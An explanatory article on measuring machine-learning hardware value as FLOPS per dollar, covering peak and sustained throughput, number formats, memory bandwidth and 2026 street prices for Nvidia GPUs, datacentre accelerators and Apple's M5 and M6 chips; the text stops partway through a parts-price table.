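# Machine-learning performance per dollar: consumer GPUs, datacentre accelerators and Apple silicon

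## What FLOPS per dollar measures and which machines it compares

FLOPS per dollar measures how much arithmetic a computer can do per second for each dollar of its price. FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. People who buy or study machine-learning hardware use the ratio to compare very different products on one scale. A card that does 100 trillion operations a second and costs $1,000 provides 100 billion FLOPS per dollar, and so does a server chip that is thirty times as fast and thirty times as expensive.

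Three kinds of product compete for machine-learning work. A consumer GPU is a graphics card for a personal computer, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. A datacentre accelerator is a chip for servers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Apple silicon is Apple's line of laptop and desktop chips, which combine an ordinary processor with a GPU.

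### The arithmetic in a neural network

Most machine learning today uses neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large rectangular grids, or matrices. To process a sentence or a picture, the computer converts it into a matrix and multiplies that by one weight matrix after another, with steps in between that take less computation. Jacob Austin, Sholto Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a deep-learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications" in *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

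Multiplying a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns by one with 3 rows and 2 columns takes 20 FLOP. Each entry of the result comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If the row is (1, 2, 3) and the column is (4, 5, 6), the entry is 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The result has four entries, and each takes the same five operations.

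Multiplying an m×n matrix by an n×p matrix gives m·p entries, each of which needs n multiplications and n−1 additions. The exact count is m·p·(2n−1), which engineers round to 2·m·n·p. The rounded formula gives 24 instead of 20 for the toy example, but at n = 4,096 the error is about one part in 8,000. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion FLOP.

Many writers use "FLOPs" for both a number of operations and operations per second, so Austin and colleagues write FLOPs/s for the rate in *How to Scale Your Model*. Below, FLOP means a number of operations and FLOPS means operations per second.

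GPU designers have built special circuits, called matrix units, for matrix multiplication. An ordinary GPU core multiplies and adds individual numbers, while a matrix unit multiplies small blocks of both matrices in a single instruction. Nvidia calls its matrix units Tensor Cores. Apple put its version, the Neural Accelerator, into each GPU core of its M5 and M6 chips.

### Number formats, peak and sustained speed

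A number format sets how many bits the computer uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently, so BF16 covers a wider range of sizes with fewer significant digits. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser, but it also allows smaller circuits and reduces the data to be moved. This is one reason the peak Nvidia lists for a single H100 rises from 67 trillion FLOPS at FP32 to 3,958 trillion at FP8.

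Quantisation stores a trained model's weights in fewer bits, which shrinks the model roughly in proportion. According to Nvidia's white paper on the chips behind the RTX 5090, the image generator FLUX.dev needs over 23 GB of memory at FP16 and less than 10 GB at FP4.

The FLOPS on a specification sheet are peak throughput, the speed the chip would reach if every relevant circuit were busy on every clock tick. The RTX 5090, for example, has 680 Tensor Cores, each of which can complete 128 BF16 operations per tick, and its clock ticks 2.407 billion times a second. Multiplying the three figures gives 209.5 trillion FLOPS, the peak Nvidia publishes for BF16.

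Sustained throughput is the speed of a real program, and utilisation is sustained throughput as a share of peak. In *Apple vs. Oranges*, Hübner, Hu and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplication on the GPU of Apple's M4 chip and reached 2.9 trillion FP32 FLOPS against a theoretical peak of 4.26 trillion, a utilisation of 68%. Large accelerators can do better on well-suited work. In *How To Scale Your Model*, Austin and colleagues put the H100 at around 80–85% of peak and Google's TPUs closer to 95%. Utilisation is lower for whole training jobs, for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a range of 20% to 70%, depending on the model's size and how engineers split it across chips. Two machines with the same peak can therefore differ considerably in sustained throughput.

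### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Memory capacity is how many bytes the memory holds, which determines whether a model fits. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read or write.

Whether bandwidth limits a program's speed depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each byte it fetches. Multiplying the same two 4,096×4,096 matrices in BF16 on an RTX 5090 involves about 101 MB of data, counting both inputs and the result. Moving that data takes 0.06 milliseconds at the card's bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, while the arithmetic takes 0.66 milliseconds at peak speed. The card can do most of the moving while it calculates, so the arithmetic determines how long the job takes. Engineers call such a job compute-bound.

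Multiplying one of those matrices by a single column of 4,096 numbers takes only 34 million FLOP, or 0.16 microseconds of arithmetic. If the card has to read the matrix from its main memory, that takes about 19 microseconds, and the Tensor Cores sit idle more than 99% of the time. This job is memory-bound, so a card with ten times the FLOPS but the same memory bandwidth would finish it no sooner.

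The difference arises because doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. Austin and colleagues argue in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of the textbook, that this is largely why designers favour networks that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, since multiplying larger matrices makes it easier to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy.

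### Three layouts

The three kinds of machine differ most in where they keep their memory and how fast data can reach it.

A consumer GPU comes on a board that plugs into a desktop computer and carries its own memory, called video memory or VRAM. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of it. Anything else the GPU needs has to come from the rest of the computer over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. The RTX 5090 uses fifth-generation PCIe, which carries 64 GB/s in each direction, so the GPU can read from VRAM 28 times as fast as over PCIe. The slower link only matters when the model doesn't fit in VRAM. The software then has to keep some of the network's layers in the computer's main memory, which is called offloading and makes the model run much more slowly.

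A datacentre accelerator has the same basic design but more expensive parts. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of chips right beside the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of it, with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s. Blackwell Ultra, the chip in Nvidia's later GB300 servers, has 288 GB at 8,000 GB/s, according to Nvidia. Its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia launched in January 2026 for delivery in the second half of the year, keeps the 288 GB but raises the bandwidth to 22,000 GB/s, as Tom's Hardware reported.

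Accelerators also have fast links to each other, because the largest models need many chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Nvidia's link, NVLink, moves 900 GB/s in and out of each H100, seven times as much as PCIe on the same chip. In a GB300 rack, it joins 72 GPUs at 1,800 GB/s each. Google's TPUs have an equivalent. Consumer cards like the RTX 5090 have only PCIe, which is a serious drawback for training a large model on a thousand cards but matters little when using one.

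Apple's chips have no separate VRAM. The processor and the GPU share one pool, called unified memory, so both can work on the same matrix without copying it. Benazir and Lin (2025) write in *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* that Nvidia designs its separate cards for the highest possible calculating speed, while Apple's design gives the GPU access to far more memory than a consumer card has. The M5 Ultra, Apple's largest chip, is available with up to 512 GB (Apple, 2026), sixteen times as much as an RTX 5090, and has two-thirds of the card's bandwidth. The M6, Apple's smallest new chip, has at most 32 GB, the same as the RTX 5090, and less than a tenth of the card's bandwidth.

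| Machine | Largest memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest link to another machine or chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (consumer GPU) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
| H100 (datacentre) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra (datacentre) | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| M5 Max (Apple) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | Thunderbolt 5, up to 15 GB/s |
| M5 Ultra (Apple) | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | Thunderbolt 5, up to 15 GB/s |

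The PCIe and NVLink speeds in the table are totals for both directions. The Thunderbolt figure is for the Mac Studio, the desktop that houses both Apple chips, and is based on the 120 gigabits per second Apple (2026) quotes for its ports.

Apple announced the M5 and M6 with only relative gains and no FLOPS figure, so anyone calculating a Mac's FLOPS per dollar has to estimate or measure the FLOPS first. Its two August 2026 press releases also differ on the M5 Ultra's peak for AI work, which is up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's in one and up to 4.3 times in the other. Older measurements of Apple's calculating speed are a poor guide to the new chips. Benazir and Lin tested the M2 and M4 and blamed part of their slowness on the lack of anything like a Tensor Core, a gap that the Neural Accelerators in the M5 and M6 fill.

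### What the machines do all day

Training creates a model. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question or draw a picture.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases with very different demands. In prefill, the model reads the user's prompt, and the computer can process all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

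Prefill is mostly the first kind of job, a large matrix times another large matrix, and arithmetic usually limits its speed. Decode for a single user is close to the second kind. The computer has to read all the model's weights for each token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. Servers can reduce this problem by decoding for many users at once, because one read of the weights then produces a token for each of them. But as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, each user still needs a separate store of data about the conversation so far, and reading these stores uses more of the chip's bandwidth when there are many users or long conversations.

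A machine's FLOPS are a fair first guide to its prefill speed but a bad guide to its decode speed for a single user, so a buyer who mostly chats with a model at home is paying largely for memory bandwidth.

### The ratio

The basic formula is a single division:

**FLOPS per dollar = FLOPS in a stated number format ÷ price in dollars**

The RTX 5090 has a peak of 209.5 trillion FLOPS at BF16 and an Nvidia list price of $1,999, which gives about 105 billion FLOPS per dollar. Few buyers in late 2026 could get the card at that price. At the start of September, TechSpot put the average at close to $5,000, in a year when graphics-card prices at one point rose 35% in three months. At $5,000, the same card delivers about 42 billion FLOPS per dollar in the same number format, 60% less than at list price.

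FLOPS per dollar measures speed, so it leaves out how long the machine will run. Some sources multiply it by a lifetime to get total operations per dollar. Epoch AI, for example, spreads the purchase price over two years and reports FLOP per dollar. By that measure, an RTX 5090 at list price comes to about 6.6 billion billion BF16 operations per dollar, if it runs at peak speed for the whole two years. No real card sustains that, and the total also leaves out electricity. FLOPS per dollar and FLOP per dollar look almost alike in print, but the second figure is 63 million times larger, because that is the number of seconds in two years.

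Anyone comparing the FLOPS per dollar of the three kinds of machine has to fix and state the number format, the price and whether it covers a bare card or a complete computer, the share of peak performance that the intended job can reach, and the hours the machine will work. Using a different price alone changed the RTX 5090's FLOPS per dollar by a factor of 2.5, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

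## Choosing which operations to count

Nvidia publishes six peak speeds for the RTX 5090, from 104.8 to 3,352 trillion operations per second. All six are correct, but they differ in which circuits do the arithmetic, how many bits each number has, how precisely the chip keeps its running totals, and whether it skips zeros. The card's FLOPS per dollar therefore varies by a factor of 32, depending on which peak is used.

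### Building a peak figure

A peak is the product of three numbers:

**Peak FLOPS = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock tick × clock ticks per second**

The RTX 5090 has 21,760 ordinary arithmetic units, called shader cores (or CUDA cores by Nvidia). In each clock cycle, a core can multiply two FP32 numbers and add a third to the result. This fused multiply-add counts as two FLOP. The clock runs at 2.407 billion cycles a second, so the peak is 21,760 × 2 × 2.407 billion, or 104.8 trillion FLOPS (104.8 TFLOPS), which matches the figure in Nvidia's white paper.

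The clock speed in this sum is the boost clock, which the card reaches only when power and temperature allow. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* sales page also gives a base clock of 2.01 GHz, at which the same sum comes to 87.5 TFLOPS. The shader cores also peak at 104.8 TFLOPS in FP16 and BF16, so the gains from shorter formats come from the matrix units.

Operations per tick is the hardest of the three numbers to find, and it varies the most. The RTX 5090 has 680 Tensor Cores and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 640, and Nvidia calls both sets fifth-generation. But four Tensor Cores together complete 256 BF16 multiply-adds per tick on the RTX 5090 and 4,096 on a datacentre Blackwell chip, according to a conference talk by Nvidia (2024). Core counts are therefore almost useless for comparing a graphics card with a server chip.

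### Running sums

The usual matrix-unit figures for the RTX 5090 are 209.5 TFLOPS in BF16, 419 in FP8 and 1,676 in FP4. Halving the bits from BF16 to FP8 doubles the speed, but halving them again to FP4 quadruples it. On the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card that uses the same GB202 chip, each halving exactly doubles the speed.

The cause is the accumulation format. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands, and the chip has to keep the running total in some format. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so from 2,048 upwards it can represent at most every second whole number. A program that adds up ones in FP16 gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reports that Apple's Neural Engine added up 16,000 ones exactly, which showed that the engine multiplies in FP16 but keeps its totals in a wider format.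 Developers of training software generally prefer FP32 totals to avoid the same rounding problem.

| Numbers multiplied | Running total | RTX 5090 (TFLOPS) | RTX PRO 6000 (TFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | FP16 | 419 | 503.8 | 1.2 |
| FP16 or BF16 | FP32 | 209.5 | 503.8 | 2.4 |
| FP8 | FP16 | 838 | 1,007.6 | 1.2 |
| FP8 | FP32 | 419 | 1,007.6 | 2.4 |
| FP4 | FP32 | 1,676 | 2,015.2 | 1.2 |

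These figures come from Nvidia's white papers for the consumer and professional cards. The PRO 6000 has 11% more active Tensor Cores and a 9% faster clock, which together make it 20% faster than the RTX 5090 in FP4. The gap is larger in BF16 and FP8 when the totals are in FP32, because the RTX 5090 then drops to half speed. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which reports training a language model on 96 of these cards, describes them as "artificially limited". The RTX 3090 and 4090 have the same restriction, but the professional cards of their generations don't.

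The fourfold increase in throughput from FP8 to FP4 on the RTX 5090 is therefore partly due to avoiding this limit. The two cards look nearly equal in FP4, but the cheaper one is much slower when training in BF16.

Hardware labelled "FP32 accumulation" does not always keep full FP32 precision. Luo and colleagues note that Hopper, the H100's GPU generation, keeps only 22 effective bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, although the nominal format is FP32.

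Real jobs gain less from short number formats than peak speeds suggest. The RTX 5090's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, and eight times as high in FP4. Nvidia (2025) found that the image generator FLUX.1-dev ran 1.7 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on that card, and 2.9 times as fast in FP4.

### Sparsity, dual issue and TOPS

Nvidia's white papers accompany every matrix-unit rate with a second number exactly twice as large, which assumes sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the Tensor Cores can skip those multiplications and finish in half the time. Ordinary models don't have zeros in this pattern, so someone has to remove weights deliberately and usually retrain the model to recover its accuracy. The lower figure, called the dense rate, is therefore more relevant to most buyers.

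Nvidia lists 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8 for the H100, but that is a sparse figure. The dense peak is 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8 and about 990 in BF16. Nvidia's headline figure for Blackwell Ultra, 15,000 TFLOPS, is dense FP4, so comparing it with the H100's 3,958 mixes different number formats as well as sparse and dense counts.

The Radeon RX 7900 XTX, an AMD consumer card, has 6,144 shader cores at 2.5 GHz, which gives 30.7 TFLOPS in FP32 by the formula above. AMD lists about 61 because each core can start two instructions in the same clock cycle, a feature called dual issue. The second instruction has to come from a short list and take its inputs from particular places in the chip's registers, so software reaches the doubled rate only when enough of its instructions can be paired.

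TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, is vaguer than FLOPS because the name doesn't specify a format or even whether the numbers are whole. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is its FP4 rate with sparsity. The highest figure for the older RTX 4090, which can't calculate in FP4, is 1,321, so the new card appears to be 2.5 times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared both cards in FP8 and found a gain of 27%.

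Laptop and phone makers also rate neural engines in TOPS. These are small, efficient matrix processors separate from the GPU. Apple's is called the Neural Engine, and it is unrelated to the Neural Accelerators inside Apple's GPU cores. TechRadar's *The AI tsunami* gives the ratings as about 11 trillion operations a second for the M1, just under 16 for the M2 and around 18 for the M3. Bryngelson measured about 12 FP16 TFLOPS on an M1-generation engine, close to its rating. He also found that the engine has twice as many lanes for 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) as for FP16, so a maker could double a TOPS rating by counting INT8 operations instead of FP16.

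The Neural Engine matters little for a comparison with graphics cards. Programs normally reach it through Apple's Core ML software, which automatically assigns each step to a processor. The open-source tools that most people use for language models on a Mac, such as MLX and llama.cpp, run on the GPU.

### Apple's ratios

Apple's two releases of 25 August 2026 give different figures for how the M5 Ultra's peak compares with those of earlier chips. The release about the chips puts it at 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's and "over 6x" the M1 Ultra's, while the release about the Mac Studio puts it at 4.3 and 9.8 times.

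Both Mac Studio numbers appear again later in that release as application results. The M5 Ultra is up to 4.3 times as fast as the M3 Ultra at generating images from text, and up to 9.8 times as fast as the M1 Ultra at reading prompts. Apple probably relabelled these results as peak compute.

The ratios in the chip release fit the hardware better than the Mac Studio numbers do. Dividing 6 by 4.5 makes the M3 Ultra at least 1.33 times as fast as the M1 Ultra. The M3 Ultra has 80 GPU cores to the M1 Ultra's 64, and the base M3 runs at 1.38 GHz to the base M1's 1.27 GHz, which together predict a ratio of 1.36. The Mac Studio numbers imply a ratio of 2.3, which core counts and clock speeds can't explain.

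### What independent tests found

Absolute figures for Apple's GPUs have to come from people who have timed the chips themselves.

Hübner and colleagues measured 2.9 FP32 TFLOPS on the base M4 before the matrix units were introduced. They multiplied square matrices with sides from 32 to 16,384 on a Mac mini, ran each test five times, and divided the exact operation count, n²(2n−1), by the elapsed time. The M1, M2 and M3 reached 1.36, 2.24 and 2.47 TFLOPS. All four results used Apple's matrix library. Two open-source programs on the same M4 GPU reached 0.54 and 0.34 TFLOPS, so the choice of software alone changed the result more than fivefold.

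*Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* (Zakharko, 2025) tested the accelerators on an iPhone 17. Its A19 chip has five GPU cores and was the first with Neural Accelerators. Zakharko expected the results to carry over to the M5. The test program repeatedly multiplied the same small blocks of numbers, so that the data stayed in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and the result depended only on arithmetic speed. It reached 7.4 TFLOPS in FP16.

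To convert this into operations per tick, Zakharko estimated the clock speed with a second test, a long chain of ordinary multiply-adds, which peaked at 1.88 TFLOPS. Each core has 128 FP32 units that do two FLOP per tick, so the five cores do 1,280 FLOP per tick, and the clock must run at about 1.46 GHz. Dividing 7.4 trillion by five cores and 1.46 billion ticks gives just over 1,000 FLOP per core per tick. Chip designers tend to use powers of two, so the true figure is very likely 1,024.

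That number also fits a design in an Apple patent published in 2025, in which each GPU core has four partitions of 32 lanes. In one tick, each lane multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products, so a core does 4 × 32 × 4 = 512 multiply-adds, or 1,024 FLOP, per tick.

The A19 was just as fast when accumulating in FP32 as in FP16, unlike the RTX 5090. One Apple GPU core therefore does as much FP16 matrix arithmetic per clock cycle as a group of four Tensor Cores on the RTX PRO 6000, and twice as much as the same size group on the RTX 5090. Nvidia leads because its GPUs have more of these groups (170 on the RTX 5090, against 40 cores on the largest M5 Max) and run them at a faster clock.

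Apple's units handle fewer formats, though. Zakharko found that they accelerate FP16 and INT8, and that INT8 runs not quite twice as fast as FP16. FP32 work seems to fall back on the ordinary units. The units did not support BF16 when he tested them, but Apple has since added it, along with 4-bit integers, according to its developer talk *Accelerate your machine learning workloads with the M5 and A19 GPUs*.

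In *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS*, Bergach (2026) ran a similar test on a Mac with a 12-core M6 and found that the GPU slowed as the matrices grew. With FP16 inputs and FP32 totals, it reached 19.6 TFLOPS on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, 17.3 on 2,048 × 2,048 and 11.0 on 4,096 × 4,096. The largest matrices probably overflow the on-chip memory, so the GPU has to wait for main memory. Zakharko calculated that one core would need 93 GB/s to stay busy if it fetched every block afresh. The ten cores of a base M5 share only about 150 GB/s.

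In FP32, the M6's matrix units reached 4.3 to 4.8 TFLOPS, about the same as its ordinary units. An all-FP32 test like the one Hübner and colleagues ran would therefore not show what the new hardware adds.

### An estimate for the M5 Max and M5 Ultra

None of these tests used an M5 Max or M5 Ultra, but three separate calculations lead to similar peaks.

| Basis of the estimate | M5 Max, 40 cores | M5 Ultra, 80 cores |
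|---|---|---|
| 1,024 FLOP per core per tick, at 1.46 to 1.75 GHz | 60–72 TFLOPS | 120–143 TFLOPS |
| Apple's 4.3 to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra | 61–64 TFLOPS | 122–127 TFLOPS |
| The M6's best result, scaled down | 60 TFLOPS | 121 TFLOPS |

The first row uses Zakharko's estimate of operations per tick. The lower clock speed is the one he derived for the A19, and the upper one is his guess for the M5 Max.

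The second row uses the M3 Ultra's peak of 28.3 TFLOPS, which is 80 cores × 256 FP32 FLOP per core per clock cycle × 1.38 GHz. The M5 Ultra is two joined M5 Max chips, so the M5 Max's figure is half the M5 Ultra's.

The third row starts from Bergach's figure of 19.6 TFLOPS for the M6. Apple rates the M6 nearly 30% above the base M5, which puts the M5 at about 15 TFLOPS, or 1.5 per core.

The base M5 offers one more check. Apple rates its peak AI compute at more than four times the M4's, as James (2025) reported in *Apple Looks to the Future of AI With New M5 Processor*. Hübner and colleagues list an M4 peak of 4.26 TFLOPS, but their own clock speed of 1.47 GHz gives only 3.8 by the formula. Four times these figures is 15 to 17 TFLOPS for ten cores, or 60 to 68 for the 40 cores of an M5 Max. (If 3.8 is right, the M4's utilisation in their test was 77% rather than 68%.)

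Reasonable working figures are 64 TFLOPS for the M5 Max and 127 for the M5 Ultra, in FP16 with FP32 totals. The true peaks could lie anywhere in the ranges in the first row, because Apple hasn't published the clock speeds and gives both of its ratios to the M3 Ultra as "up to". BF16 may also run at a different speed from FP16. The cheaper versions of both chips have fewer GPU cores, so their figures should be proportionally lower.

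A sustained result suggests that the estimates aren't far too high. In *BaseRT*, Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann (2026) report that an M5 Pro read prompts at 498 tokens a second with a model of 27 billion weights. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiply-add, or two operations, per token, so the chip was doing about 27 TFLOPS of useful work. If it had 20 GPU cores, that would scale to 54 TFLOPS on an M5 Max, a little below the estimated peak, as expected for a real program.

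### Total Processing Performance

Since halving the bits usually doubles the speed, multiplying speed by bit width should give about the same result in every format. US export controls on AI chips use this idea. The October 2023 rules define Total Processing Performance (TPP) as a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The calculation leaves out sparsity and uses whichever format gives the highest result.

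The idea works for the RTX PRO 6000, whose TPP is about 8,061 in BF16, FP8 or FP4. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, and the M5 Ultra's is about 2,000 on the estimate above. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704 in FP4 but only 3,352 in BF16 with FP32 accumulation. Because the rule takes the highest figure, the RTX 5090's official TPP is 17% below the PRO 6000's, although it has less than half the speed for BF16 training.

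TPP also treats four FP4 operations as equal to one BF16 operation. That makes it a fair measure of how much circuitry a chip has, which suits a regulator, but it is less useful to a buyer, whose job may not tolerate FP4. TPP does not account for memory either, so an M5 Ultra with 512 GB has the same TPP as one with far less, and a graphics card's faster memory does not raise its TPP.

### Matching the format to the job

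The rule is to count dense operations in the number format the job uses for multiplication, with running totals kept at the precision it needs, on the circuits its software uses. For training and fine-tuning, that normally means BF16 with FP32 totals. This is also the best default for comparing the three kinds of machine, as long as FP16 can stand in for BF16 on Apple's chips, because all three have matrix units that support 16-bit multiplication with FP32 totals.

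| Machine | FP32, shader cores (TFLOPS) | BF16 or FP16, FP32 totals (TFLOPS) | Shortest format (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 209.5 | 1,676 (FP4) |
| H100 | 67 | 990 | 1,979 (FP8) |
| M5 Max (estimated) | 16 | 64 | 118 (INT8) |
| M5 Ultra (estimated) | 32 | 127 | 236 (INT8) |

The H100 is 4.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090 in the middle column and only 1.2 times as fast in the last one. The RTX 5090 beats both in FP32, but few machine-learning jobs now do most of their work in that format.

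Some jobs mix formats, so their peak has to be weighted by the share of operations in each. In the training run by Luo and colleagues, 72% of the operations were in FP8 and 28% in BF16. Adding up the time each share takes gives the peak for this mix: 1 ÷ (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOPS. Averaging the two peaks in those proportions gives 360 TFLOPS, which is too high because the slower BF16 operations take up more than 28% of the time. Their cards sustained a median of 238 TFLOPS in the first phase of training, which would be an impossible 114% utilisation if measured against the BF16 peak alone.

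Quantised models are the easiest case to get wrong because programs often store weights in one format and multiply them in another. Much of the software that runs 4-bit models unpacks the weights to FP16 just before using them, so quantisation saves memory and bandwidth but the chip still computes at its FP16 speed. Nvidia's FP4 figure applies only when both the model and the software use FP4 arithmetic. For a 4-bit model that runs in FP16 on both machines, the RTX 5090 has about 1.6 times the peak speed of an M5 Ultra, or about 3.3 times if the software keeps its running totals in FP16. Using the card's FP4 figure because the model is "4-bit" would wrongly suggest that the card is 13 times as fast.

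## Choosing which price to divide by

The RTX 5090 has the same peak speed whoever sells it, but its lowest US price ranged from $4,999 to $9,400 between September and November 2026. Anyone calculating performance per dollar has to choose between list and street price, a bare card and a complete computer, basic and upgraded memory, and new and used hardware, and also has to date each price.

### List price and street price

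The list price is what the maker recommends, and the street price is what shops charge for a card in stock. List prices are suited to comparing designs, for example to see whether one generation of cards offers more arithmetic per dollar than the last, because shortages don't affect them. Someone about to buy a card needs the street price.

Retail prices were once close to list prices. One Zotac RTX 5090 cost $2,250 in September 2025, 13% above list, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. A year later the same model was the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States, at $4,999.

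Two weeks after that, shops had almost no stock of their own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* found only third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon, asking from about $6,400 to $9,500. The cheapest Newegg offer came from a seller rated 2.8 out of 5, and recent reviews of the cheapest Amazon seller complained of orders that never arrived. Buyers may not be able to get a card at the prices such sellers ask.

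| Date | RTX 5090, US price | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | List price |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | One Zotac model |
| June 2026 | $4,299 | Median |
| 17 August 2026 | $4,800 | Cheapest at Newegg |
| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | Cheapest found |
| 14 September 2026 | $6,395 | Cheapest third-party offer |
| September 2026 | $6,890 | TechSpot survey, cheapest in stock |
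| October 2026 | $9,400 | TechSpot survey, cheapest in stock |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 | Cheapest at Newegg |

The survey in the table, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), is the most careful of these sources. Tim Schiesser used price-comparison sites in ten countries to find the cheapest example of each card, then checked that a buyer could order it at that price. The results are therefore minimum prices, often for a basic model at a single shop, and fancier versions cost more.

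3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026), a Chinese report of the same survey, says average prices rose 15% in August, 7% in September and 10% in October, which compound to the 35% rise. Excluding the RTX 5090, the average card cost 44% more than its list price after adjustment for exchange rates and local taxes.

A minimum price can jump when only a few cards are on sale. The cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States went from $310 to $420 in one month, while in most of the other countries it rose only a little. The $9,400 for the RTX 5090 may be a similar spike. By mid-November, Newegg had 21 versions of the card, 11 of which it sold and shipped itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the cheapest at $6,599, or 3.3 times the list price. That is the best current figure because it is the most recent and comes from a shop with cards in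 stock.

Tax can also distort comparisons between countries. German shop prices include 19% value-added tax, while American prices leave out sales tax. On 1 September, the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost €4,850, or about $5,620, which looks 12% more expensive than the American card. Without the tax, it cost about $4,720, or 6% less than the American card.

Street prices have not risen evenly, so using them can change the ranking of the cards as well as the ratios between them. Kampman (2026), in *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti*, reported $1,199 as the lowest price yet for that mid-range Nvidia card in the Black Friday sales, 1.6 times its $749 list price. An RTX 5090 costs 2.7 times as much as an RTX 5070 Ti at list prices and 5.5 times as much at November's prices, so its FLOPS per dollar relative to the 5070 Ti has fallen by about half.

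The RTX 5080 lies between them. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, compared the $2,000 price with Nvidia's $999 launch price. TechSpot's survey for the same month found the cheapest one at $2,200, so two careful checks days or weeks apart can differ by 10%.

The prices of AMD's cards had risen less by the summer. Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) listed the Radeon RX 9070 XT at $719 in August, 20% above its $599 list price. Its price rose another 12% in October, on average across TechSpot's ten countries. If it also rose 7% in September, in line with the general increase, the card cost about $860 by the end of October.

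### The memory shortage

DRAM, the standard type of working memory, comes as HBM for accelerators, GDDR for graphics cards and DDR5 for desktop computers. A few companies make nearly all of it, and a factory that makes more of one kind has less capacity for the others. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in card prices to huge orders for AI datacentres. Wccftech (2026) reported that as supplies ran short, Nvidia and AMD adjusted shipments of each card according to demand for it and how much memory it has.

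Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 GB or 16 GB of memory and the same GPU, so the price gap between the two versions is a rough price for 8 GB of graphics memory. The gap is $50 at list price. Based on the median prices in Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026), it was $100 in June 2026 and $275 in August. An extra gigabyte therefore cost about $34 in August, compared with about $6 at list price.

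Some of that increase reflects demand, because buyers who want to run AI models at home prefer the larger version. TechSpot's August survey (2026) reported that the 8 GB card often sold below its list price in the first half of 2026, and called it a card few people wanted. However, Club386 found only a loose link between a card's memory and its price rise over the summer, and the price of the 12 GB RTX 5070 rose 36% while that of the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti didn't rise at all.

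### A bare card or a whole computer

A graphics card needs a host, meaning the rest of the machine, including a processor, main memory, storage and a power supply. Someone who already owns a suitable desktop computer can divide by the price of the card alone, but a buyer starting from nothing has to include the price of the host, as does anyone comparing a card with a Mac.

In August 2026, a complete computer briefly cost less than its graphics card did on its own. Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800* found an HP desktop with an RTX 5090 on sale for $4,390, when the cheapest card alone cost $4,800. The HP's processor, memory and storage were worth about $830 at shop prices, so the buyer was in effect paying about $3,560 for the card, or less once the case and power supply are counted. At its regular price of $5,380, the HP cost more than the card alone, as did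 a $5,596 machine from the PC builder iBuyPower.

The bargain had ended by 8 November, when neither HP nor Lenovo had an RTX 5090 desktop that a customer could readily buy, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP*. Most buyers now have to add the price of a host computer to the price of a card.

One way to estimate what a host costs in late 2026 is to add up the parts. Windows Central's August prices were $300 for a mid-range processor, $330 for 16 GB of DDR5 and $200 for a 1 TB drive. A machine for running AI models should have at least 32 GB of main memory, to match the card's memory.

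| Part | Price |
|---|---|
| Processor | $300 |
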